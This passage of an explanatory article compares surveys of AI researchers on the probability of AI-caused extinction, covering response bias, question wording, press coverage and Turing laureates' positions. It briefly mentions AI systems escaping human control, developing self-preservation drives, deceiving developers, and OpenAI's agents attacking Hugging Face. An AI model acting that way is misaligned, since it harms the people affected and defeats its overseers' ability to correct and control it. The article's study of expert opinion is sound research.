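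Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5 percent meant something like one in a million. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents entered 10, 50 or more. Respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, though one would expect them to have met other examples of rare events and lowered their estimates. These are good reasons to think that respondents did not mean one in a million, but they are less useful for telling 5 percent from 2 percent, since people often use 5 percent loosely for something unlikely that they would not ignore.

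Surveys with other questions and participants have produced lower figures. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In 2022 Karger's group asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3 percent, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38 percent. Karger's group asked only about extinction, so its figures should be lower than ESPAI's. AI Impacts acknowledges that its respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, because some wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

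### Who answered, and who did not

Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher who had criticized Hinton's warning in the Associated Press story, asked who responds to such a survey. About 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. A reader of Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected in a comment that researchers who did not worry about AI risk might never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias.

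Nonresponse could, in theory, bias the result greatly. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, but 85 percent of the invited researchers did not reply. The true share among everyone invited would be about 6 percent if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 10 percent, and about 91 percent if they would all have answered 10 percent or more. Neither extreme is remotely likely, but having thousands of respondents can't close the gap between them. The accuracy of the 38 percent figure depends on how similar the nonrespondents are to the people who replied.

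Grace gave several reasons to think that the researchers who answered the survey and those who didn't are fairly similar. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, so most people could not have known that it would ask about extinction. Respondents could also earn $50, which gave people with no interest in the topic a reason to take part. Only about 15 percent of the people who looked at any questions left without answering, which limits how many could have left because they disliked the questions. Extinction also did not come up until the third page.

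About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and hardly anyone skipped the extinction questions. Grace calculated the effect of a worst case in which the people who dropped out were the least worried 5 percent and the next least worried 5 percent skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now found at about the 45th percentile, from a slightly less worried respondent. That answer is also 5 percent, so the median would not change.

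Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, including those who could not remember thinking about it at all. This group's median estimate was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10 percent of respondents said the subject was a particular interest, so AI safety campaigners can't have produced the headline figure by filling in the survey in large numbers.

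For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people who chose to attend an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question. Before the event, their median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent. The wording and date differed slightly from ESPAI's, but much of the gap between the results probably came from the kind of person who attends such an event. ESPAI's respondents were clearly far less self-selected.

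Grace's evidence is weaker against the opposite kind of selection. A researcher who thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense may recognize the survey or its organizers and refuse to take part. Such researchers have thought about the issue and did not respond, so they are missing from the group of respondents who had hardly thought about it. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them had declined partly to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. One of their concerns was that long-term risks were drawing attention away from existing problems. These twelve replies show that such refusals happen, but they are far too few to show how common they are.

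Known differences in response rates could have biased the survey's results in either direction. Women were about a third less likely to respond than researchers overall, and those who did expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting only for their lower response rate would raise the survey's overall estimates of those risks.

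Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on reducing AI risk, paid for the survey. Grace answered that funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please the donors. This is a convincing answer to the charge of rigging the results. Donors can still influence which questions researchers have the money to ask, and people worried about extinction would be expected to fund a survey that asks about it.

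The 5 percent may be a poor estimate of the danger even if it accurately reflects researchers' opinions. Respondents who had barely considered the subject are useful to Grace because they had no cause to promote, but their estimates were probably hasty. AI Impacts makes the more modest claim that the results disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey supports that claim, and would even if non-response bias had doubled the share of worried researchers.

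### What language researchers thought before ChatGPT

The NLP Community Metasurvey is earlier evidence and came largely from NYU. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a large language model, so it is not a guide to what these researchers think now.

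To survey people active in the field, the organizers required recent publications, and 327 respondents qualified. They made up about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers in the target group, a much lower share than ESPAI reached. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64 percent disagreed.

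A respondent could agree without believing that AI will become superintelligent or even very capable. For example, a crude military system might mistake a flock of birds for incoming missiles and launch a counterattack. "Plausible" is also vague, since someone who put the chance at 3 percent could reasonably have answered either way. In ESPAI's 2022 round, held that same summer, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The two results are hard to compare because the surveys reached different researchers and asked different questions, and ESPAI told respondents to assume that machines would surpass humans at every task.

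The 36 percent figure still helps in judging Kyunghyun Cho's remark, a year later, that a fringe group was driving the debate about existential risk. Even if effective altruists were such a group, more than a third of the language researchers who answered a survey run by Cho's NYU colleagues had already agreed that AI might cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war.

The survey was a "metasurvey" because respondents gave their own opinions and also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their predictions often differed from what their colleagues believed. For instance, respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that making models bigger would be enough to solve practical problems.

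These mistakes matter in news stories because reporters often let one scientist describe the opinion of the whole field, as the BBC did with LeCun's tweet about face-palming. LeCun knows many AI researchers, but people tend to know colleagues who work on similar problems and share their outlook, and they hear most from the most outspoken. Even an honest, well-connected scientist can therefore misjudge how many researchers hold each view.

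*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports that 44 percent of those asked in the ESPAI survey thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10 percent thought they disagreed a lot. Since respondents' predicted dates were spread over many decades, some respondents were probably wrong about how typical their views were.

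### Smaller catastrophes and faster progress

The answers look more alarming when "catastrophe" covers smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing how the others replied. The panel of 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic outcomes included those with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Someone who read only "experts see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" might compare it with Hinton's similar number for extinction, even though the two estimates are for very different outcomes.

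Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve. Experts who made predictions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the risk of a deadly global catastrophe from AI about five times higher if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress was riskier because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the study's threshold of killing 10 percent of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, which is similar to LeCun's argument about jets.

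Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey were divided about how fast they wanted AI to progress. Thirty-five percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 percent preferred the current speed, and 39 percent preferred something faster. Opinion may have shifted since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. That result concerns the most advanced systems rather than AI progress in general, so comparing the two surveys gives only a rough sign of how far opinion has moved.

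## Why did another large survey find that only 3% worry most about existential risk?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey that asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only about 3 percent of the answers were about existential risk. The question was not about how likely a disaster was. In ESPAI, which did ask about likelihood, the median researcher had put the chance of such an outcome at 5 percent. The same person could consistently give that estimate and still worry most about something else.

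### Whom UCL asked

The UCL team specializes in the social study of science and technology. It had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so it built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language from 2020 to early 2024. These papers had 165,226 authors. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take the survey. It sent two reminders and offered no payment.

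ESPAI's respondents had all published at one of six leading venues. UCL surveyed a broader group that included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. About three-quarters of this group said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations. They came from 92 countries, but the survey was only in English, and just 8 percent of those who named a country worked in China. They answered two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their worries may have changed since.

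### Sorting the answers

The team analyzed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which had something written in the box. Software for finding common topics didn't produce useful results, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the others helped revise them. They ended up with 51 categories and could put each answer in up to three. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "subjective judgment" shaped the categories.

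Opinion was so scattered that even the most common worry, malicious use, made up only 11 percent of answers. Other misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the loss of jobs (7 percent) followed. Existential risk came sixteenth, behind hype, bias and privacy, with 3.4 percent, or about 126 people.

The size of a category depends on where the sorters draw its boundaries, and several other categories contain worries close to existential risk.

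| Category | Share of answers | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Relying on AI for important decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
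| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable |

Together these categories add up to 12 percent, but the actual share of answers in this area may be lower because some answers may be in two or three of the categories. Many of these people were probably not thinking of a permanent disaster, and the one who called AGI "interesting" may not have been worried at all. But the answer about disempowerment would fit ESPAI's questions well, since they covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". UCL's 3 percent therefore counts something narrower than what ESPAI asked about.

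O'Donovan and colleagues grouped malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and reported that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of these. They gave no similar total for worries about advanced AI, so comparing the 25 percent with the 3 percent means comparing four categories with one. Karanam warned that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", partly because more people had mentioned the control or alignment of future AI.

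The malicious use category may also include some fears of catastrophe. Karanam found that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind. Someone thinking of an engineered virus and someone thinking of fake product reviews could both have written "bad actors". We can therefore learn very little from the survey about how many researchers fear a catastrophe that humanity would survive.

### How one researcher can give both answers

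Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, probably late in this century. She is also almost certain that fake videos will disrupt an election in her country within a few years. She writes 5 percent, the median answer, when AI Impacts asks her for the chance of extinction. But when UCL asks what worries her most, she writes "fake videos", and the team files her answer under misinformation.

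If every AI researcher thought as she does, ESPAI would find a median of 5 percent and UCL would find that nobody worries most about existential risk. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent might still name it as their greatest worry, because nothing else could be as bad. Asking people what worries them most doesn't measure how likely they think it is, and it leaves out any serious concern they rank second.

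Only 9 percent of answers to the open question in UCL's survey mentioned misinformation. Yet 77 percent of the same survey's respondents agreed that AI makes misinformation worse, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, a summary of an article in the journal Nature. The 3 percent figure likewise doesn't mean that the other 97 percent are relaxed about extinction. The share who worry about it to some degree could be much larger than 3 percent, but this question can't show how large.

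Together, the two results are still puzzling. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. A researcher who ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first even at 1 percent. Since few researchers put it first, most either don't rank their worries this way or don't mean the 5 percent very literally.

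The first explanation is quite plausible, because people tend to worry about things that are close, familiar and possible to do something about. The second is also plausible, given how loosely people use small percentages. If it is right, ESPAI's median overstates how seriously researchers take the danger. Neither survey can settle this, because neither team asked the same people both questions. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace accepts that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues than about human extinction, though she calls her evidence anecdotal.

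*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a third wording, and 78 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts could easily agree with that statement without committing to a probability or putting catastrophe ahead of other problems. A reporter could choose 78 percent, 5 percent or 3 percent for a headline about how experts see AI disaster, and each would give readers a different impression.

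### Optimism and belief in human-level AI

Eighty-seven percent of UCL's respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks are greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public a similar question in 2023, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

The 87 percent combines two different opinions. According to Santa Cruz Works, 54 percent of the researchers expected more benefits than risks, which leaves about a third who thought the two were balanced. Someone who thinks AI's risks are as large as its enormous benefits takes those risks seriously. Even an optimist can think there is a small chance of extinction, as many of ESPAI's optimists did.

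O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI, roughly human-level AI, was inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and the rest chose neither. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. These differences make sense, because people who think AGI may never arrive have little reason to fear it and are more likely to be annoyed by promises of it.

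But about 95 percent of the people who thought AGI inevitable named something other than existential risk as their main worry. They were also much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So LeCun is far from the only person who expects machines to match humans and opposes slowing down. The team did not define AGI, so some respondents may have pictured a very good office assistant and others a superintelligence.

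O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as a potential superintelligence. The many worries about misuse and jobs support this conclusion. But half the respondents called AGI inevitable, which is harder to reconcile with it unless most of them expect AGI to be fairly ordinary too.

The share who worried most about existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry, according to Karanam. This is some evidence against the idea that people who work for companies are generally more frightened than professors. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, because "industry" includes every kind of firm that employs AI researchers. On another of the laureates' disputes, most respondents agreed with LeCun that advanced AI models should be open source, although the team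 did not define "open source" either.

### The argument between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts asked the wrong kind of question. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

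Grace agrees with part of the first criticism. She writes that researchers' predictions vary so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. But she argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that knowing what many well-informed people think is better than relying on whoever happens to be advising the government.

The charge that ESPAI hid the diversity of opinion is only partly right. Its answers ran from zero to very high numbers, which showed disagreement clearly, and its respondents also rated eleven other AI scenarios. But a single number doesn't show how uncertain each person is. Someone who writes "5 percent" might think that anything from 1 to 30 percent is reasonable. Respondents also could not easily raise a worry that AI Impacts had not thought of, such as hype, which 5 percent of UCL's answers mentioned. UCL's open-ended question was better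 for finding out what comes to mind unprompted.

The wording can also affect who takes part. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, one of ESPAI's critics, but he declined after reading the questions. If many researchers did the same, the questions that UCL objects to would have kept some of the least worried people out of the results. The effect was probably small, since few people who looked at the questions left without answering any.

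Grace criticized UCL's methods in the FAQ, which came out on October 31, 2025, according to the AI Impacts blog. She wrote that only 4 percent of the people UCL invited had responded, compared with 15 percent for ESPAI. She also complained that the team was not transparent about how it selected its sample, had apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys, and did not seem to have reported any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

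UCL gives its response rate as 7.6 percent, not 4. Both figures come from UCL's own numbers:

7,595 started ÷ 99,516 invited = 7.6%

5,318 finished ÷ 99,516 invited = 5.3%

4,260 analyzed ÷ 99,516 invited = 4.3%

UCL counted everyone who began the survey, while Grace counted only the people whose answers the team used. Her comparison is a little unfair, because ESPAI's 15 percent response rate includes everyone who entered any answer. On that basis, UCL's response rate was 7.6 percent, and ESPAI's was about twice as high. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were 5.3 percent for UCL and 14 percent for ESPAI, which is more than twice as high. Of the people who started UCL's survey, 30 percent did not finish it, compared with about 5 percent for ESPAI.

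UCL's low response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size, though its sample could still be biased. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that around 10 percent is normal when organizers invite more than 20,000 people, and UCL invited nearly five times that many.

The team's exclusion of 1,058 completed surveys is less suspicious than Grace's summary might suggest. According to its paper, the team used only surveys from people who had finished and had clicked "yes" on the consent form. If all of the excluded surveys lacked consent, the team had to leave them out. The team also describes how it built its list of authors, although it calls the method "purposive, convenience sampling". AI Impacts chose its six venues too, but then invited every author there whom it could contact.

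Grace's most damaging point is about non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer surveys like theirs probably don't represent the whole field, but don't estimate how much this matters. Fewer than 4 percent of the people they invited answered the open question. Anyone who rejects ESPAI because only 15 percent of researchers responded has even more reason to reject UCL's 3 percent figure.

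The bias could go in either direction. An unpaid survey might attract people who care about AI's effects on society and would naturally mention jobs or misinformation, or people who are already alarmed. But UCL's main conclusion would hold even if the true share were three times as high, because existential risk would still be the greatest worry of only about one researcher in ten. UCL's survey is the better source on what researchers bring up unprompted, though ESPAI is better for finding out how likely they think disaster is.

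### What other surveys can add

O'Donovan and colleagues compare their results with three more surveys, none of which provides a probability of catastrophe.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, received survey responses from 475 members. Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that LeCun's doubts about today's methods were common, at least in that group. But the question measured skepticism about capabilities, not risk, and someone who expects AGI to come from a new method could still be terrified of it. The result is also compatible with UCL's finding that half of researchers think AGI is inevitable, since UCL's question did not specify how AGI would arrive. Seventy-seven percent of the AAAI respondents prioritized systems with an acceptable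 balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI, a position Hinton and LeCun could both accept.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them statistically by the pattern of their answers. The largest group, 41 percent, was ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21 percent were positive and about 10 percent skeptical. Among the public, only 21 percent were ambivalent and 4 percent positive. A story that quotes one worried scientist and one optimistic one therefore leaves out the most common attitude in this survey. But the study was about AI's social impacts in general, so the high risks that ambivalent scientists saw might be unemployment or surveillance rather than extinction.

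The Pew Research Center compared the American public with 1,013 people it called AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation, which suggests that optimism about AI can coexist with support for regulation. Pew asked how people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, and a person can feel good about most of these effects and still think there is a small chance of disaster.

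### How the 3 percent reached readers

The 3% figure was not prominent at first. The published summary of *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL team's first report on the survey, lists thirteen findings, and none of them mentions existential risk. One finding is that researchers "do not speak with one voice". Tech Brew (2025) ended its story on the report with a similar message, quoting the team's view that researchers' hopes and fears are "broader and more complex" than the public debate suggests.

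Later accounts of the survey focused on the 3 percent figure. The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", answers the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat. The text correctly says that 3 percent were *most* worried about it, but the subtitle implies that researchers are not concerned. The 2026 paper is more careful, and its abstract says that only 3 percent of researchers "prioritise" existential risks.

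Nature used the 3% figure on April 21, 2026, in an article by Elizabeth Gibney headlined "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The UCL survey recorded which worry researchers named first in 2024. A danger can be realistic even if most people name a different one first, so the survey doesn't show whether the warnings are realistic.

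Intelligibberish, a small commentary site, left the word "most" out of its headline, which made it seem that 97 percent of researchers did not worry about extinction at all. It also described the 3 percent as a share of "the people actually building the systems", although most respondents worked in universities or research organizations and some only studied how other people use AI.

By November, readers got nearly the opposite impression. Sandle reported on the new survey, in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development, and wrote that unease about the pace was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The survey's result does not contradict UCL's either, because a researcher who worries most about jobs or malicious use may also want AI companies to slow down.

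## How well can three laureates stand in for thousands of researchers?

Suppose a reporter calls three AI researchers at random and finds that two are worried about existential risk and one is not. That could easily happen whether a quarter of the field is worried or nine-tenths. The three laureates are an even less reliable guide to the field's opinion, because they are not a random sample.

### What three random researchers would show

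Let p be the share of researchers who are worried. Take p = 0.36, the share in Samuel Bowman's survey of language researchers who found an AI catastrophe plausible. The chance that the first two people on the phone are worried and the third is not is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.083. The unworried person could equally well have been the first or second call, so there are three ways to get the same split, and its total chance is three times as large:

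chance of two worried and one not = 3 × p² × (1 − p)

This comes to about 0.25. If two-thirds of researchers are worried, as the laureates' own split suggests, the same formula gives 0.44.

| Result of three random calls | If 36% of researchers are worried | If 67% are worried |
|---|---|---|
| All three worried | 5% | 30% |
| Two worried, one not | 25% | 44% |
| One worried, two not | 44% | 22% |
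| None worried | 26% | 4% |

The two-to-one split is less than twice as likely in the more worried field as in the other. A reporter who considered the two fields equally plausible before calling the laureates should now put the probability of the more worried one at only about 64 percent.

The same reasoning works for every possible value of p. A reporter with no prior opinion starts by treating all shares from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, then gives each share a weight in proportion to how likely it makes the result of the three calls. Shares near 67 percent get the most weight, and shares near 0 or 100 get almost none. Adding up the weights gives a short formula:

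chance that the true share is below x = 4x³ − 3x⁴

This is about 5 percent for x = 0.25 and about 95 percent for x = 0.90, so there is a 90 percent chance that the true share of worried researchers is between 25 and 90 percent. The chance that they are a majority is about 69 percent, up from 50 percent before the calls. The reporter has learned little more than that a field of entirely calm researchers would be very unlikely to produce this result.

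Calling more researchers would make the estimate much more precise. If 300 chosen at random split two to one, the range would shrink to roughly 62 to 71 percent. Even 30 would be enough to tell the two fields in the table apart about 95 percent of the time. That is too many calls for a story due that evening, but a newspaper that covers the subject for three years could make them.

### Why the laureates are a worse sample

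The calculation works only if reporters are equally likely to call any researcher. But ACM chose the laureates for their inventions, and editors chose them because they were famous. The laureates differ from most of their colleagues in age, influence and wealth. They are also all men, which may affect which dangers they bring up. In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8 percent of women named bias as their main worry about AI, compared with 4 percent of men.

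The calculation also assumes that the three opinions are independent, but the laureates have known each other for decades and in 2015 wrote a review of deep learning together for Nature. Statisticians have a standard correction for people whose answers tend to resemble each other:

effective number of people = 3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

The correlation between the three laureates' opinions, r, runs from 0 for strangers to 1 for people who always agree. If r were 0.5, the three laureates' opinions would be as informative as those of one and a half random researchers. Nobody knows the real value, except that it is below 1 because the laureates disagree.

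A more serious problem is that reporters quoted the laureates partly because they disagreed. If an editor asked for one worried scientist and one calm one, a reporter could find such a pair whether 36, 67 or 95 percent of the field was worried, so readers couldn't learn the proportion from the story. The problem is slightly less severe with the laureates, because ACM had chosen the three before the dispute began. But if all three had agreed, a reporter who wanted a debate could have called another famous researcher, such as Andrew Ng.

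Three people can still disprove a claim about all researchers. Hinton's views are enough to show that some serious researchers fear extinction, and LeCun's that some do not. Many readers in the spring of 2023 probably didn't know that any serious researchers feared extinction, so the stories were worth publishing. But readers could not learn from them how many researchers held each view.

### The space between Hinton and LeCun

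In September 2026 Hinton called a 10 percent chance of disaster within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, citing a 2023 post in which he put it below 1 percent. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 5 percent. The two laureates' estimates therefore fall on either side of the survey median, and their average is very close to it.

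The midpoint between two opposing experts would match the survey median only by luck. The same paper contrasts LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 percent. The midpoint between those two is about 50 percent, ten times the survey median. The median will fall between almost any two people with opposite views, so knowing the two extremes doesn't help a reader find it.

It is unclear which laureate the typical researcher is closer to. Five percent is half of Hinton's figure but more than five times LeCun's, which makes Hinton look closer. However, Hinton's figure covered only one decade. If the risk stayed constant, 10 percent per decade would come to about 65 percent over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65), whereas the median answer to AI Impacts' question about the next 100 years was still 5 percent. On that reading, LeCun is much closer, though Hinton did not intend his figure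 for such detailed calculations.

The stories leave out hopeful researchers who still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent but worry more about other things. None of the laureates represents them. It isn't obvious whether to count these researchers as worried, so p, the share of researchers who are worried, depends on how "worried" is defined.

LeCun is a much better proxy for researchers on whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. Only 27 percent of the experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that these methods can, so a reporter who quoted LeCun to show that researchers doubt them would have been reasonably accurate.

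### Counting other Turing laureates

The Center for AI Safety's count of three Turing laureates behind its extinction statement could not show disagreement, because people could only sign in support. The number of laureates on the list later grew without anyone changing their mind. Andrew Barto signed in 2023, when the center listed him only as author of a standard textbook. ACM (2025) announced on March 5, 2025 that he and Richard Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The center also lists Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 award. Barto, Sifakis, Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman bring the total to at least five laureates, though the center puts Hellman and Sifakis under "Other Notable Figures", not "AI Scientists". All five endorsed making the risk of extinction a global priority, but signing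 did not involve giving a probability.

Barto's and Sutton's views are harder to classify than the fact that one signed and the other didn't would suggest. When they won the award, both criticized AI companies for releasing products without enough testing and for caring too much about profit. heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* made clear that they were not predicting doomsday. *Rich Sutton awarded A.M. Turing Award for Reinforcement Learning Research*, a page from the Canadian AI institute Amii, includes one headline in which the winners warn "again" of AI dangers and another in which Sutton calls doomers "out of line", two positions he could consistently hold.

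Sutton was blunter that September. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai, he said that fear of AI was "exaggerated" and that some of the people and organizations stoking it benefited from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). This is close to LeCun's complaint about Anthropic. A reporter can therefore find one scientist on each side among the 2024 winners, just as with Hinton and LeCun.

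Judea Pearl, who won an earlier Turing Award, does not fit either side. In November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized and published a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control and then racing to build it first. A person could sign because they think the danger is real and Anthropic is making it worse, or because they think Anthropic is using exaggerated fears to gain power.

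People with both kinds of reason seem to have signed. The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, who did not sign the extinction statement, signed this one. So did Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to AI Impacts' survey questions. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quoted the organizer Dan Hendrycks as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

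Pearl's signature therefore doesn't indicate his p(doom). The notes to Sam Harris's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a podcast interview with Pearl, are slightly more helpful. They list two AI topics: why language models won't lead to AGI, and concerns about alignment in the race to build it. This suggests that Pearl is skeptical of language models' capabilities but takes alignment seriously, which is hard to fit into a story with two sides.

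The ratio changes with the group that a writer chooses to count.

| Laureates counted | Signed the 2023 statement | Publicly dismissed such fears | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of the 2018 award | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Winners of the 2024 award | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both awards together | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Known signatories only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight laureates discussed here | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The table leaves out any Turing laureate who has not taken a prominent position, so even its last row is not a survey of laureates. Moderate opinions are probably missing most often, because laureates who think the risk is small but worth some research have little reason to sign a statement or give an angry speech.

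### Who counts as an expert?

A researcher can invent reinforcement learning without studying how advanced AI might escape control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes Yampolskiy's argument that most AI researchers specialize in one branch of the subject and are not automatically experts on safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

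The comparison with cybersecurity is fair up to a point. A safety researcher has probably spent more time than a computer vision researcher thinking about how an AI system could deceive its developers. But cybersecurity experts regularly find out whether they were right, because attackers break into some systems and fail to break into others. Safety researchers can test their ideas on existing AI systems, but they have no past cases against which to check a forecast of extinction. Knowing more about the arguments may not make them much better at estimating its probability.

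Severin Field, who wrote the paper, tried to find out how much AI experts know about AI safety and whether that knowledge affects their opinions. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some of the subgoals Hinton warns about.

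Sixty-three percent of the respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Only 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) Yet 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many of them must have met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves, so respondents who didn't know the term may still have known the argument.

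### Two clusters with people in between

Field also asked the experts how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms.

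The clusters resemble the dispute between LeCun and Hinton, but many respondents did not fit neatly into either, so the two men are imperfect proxies. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 121 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They might think that newspapers exaggerate the danger but that someone should still work on it.

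Respondents even disagreed about what other people get wrong about catastrophic risk. When Field asked for the biggest misconception, one person wrote that people think AI will destroy humans, and another wrote that people "rule out" catastrophe.

### Does knowledge make researchers worry?

The least worried respondents were the least familiar with AI safety. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having encountered the arguments. This is plausible, since a researcher who has not thought about subgoals has no particular reason to expect a machine to resist being switched off.

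But worry could also come first. A researcher who already fears AI has a reason to read about alignment, while one who thinks the subject is science fiction probably won't read about it. Both explanations predict the pattern Field found.

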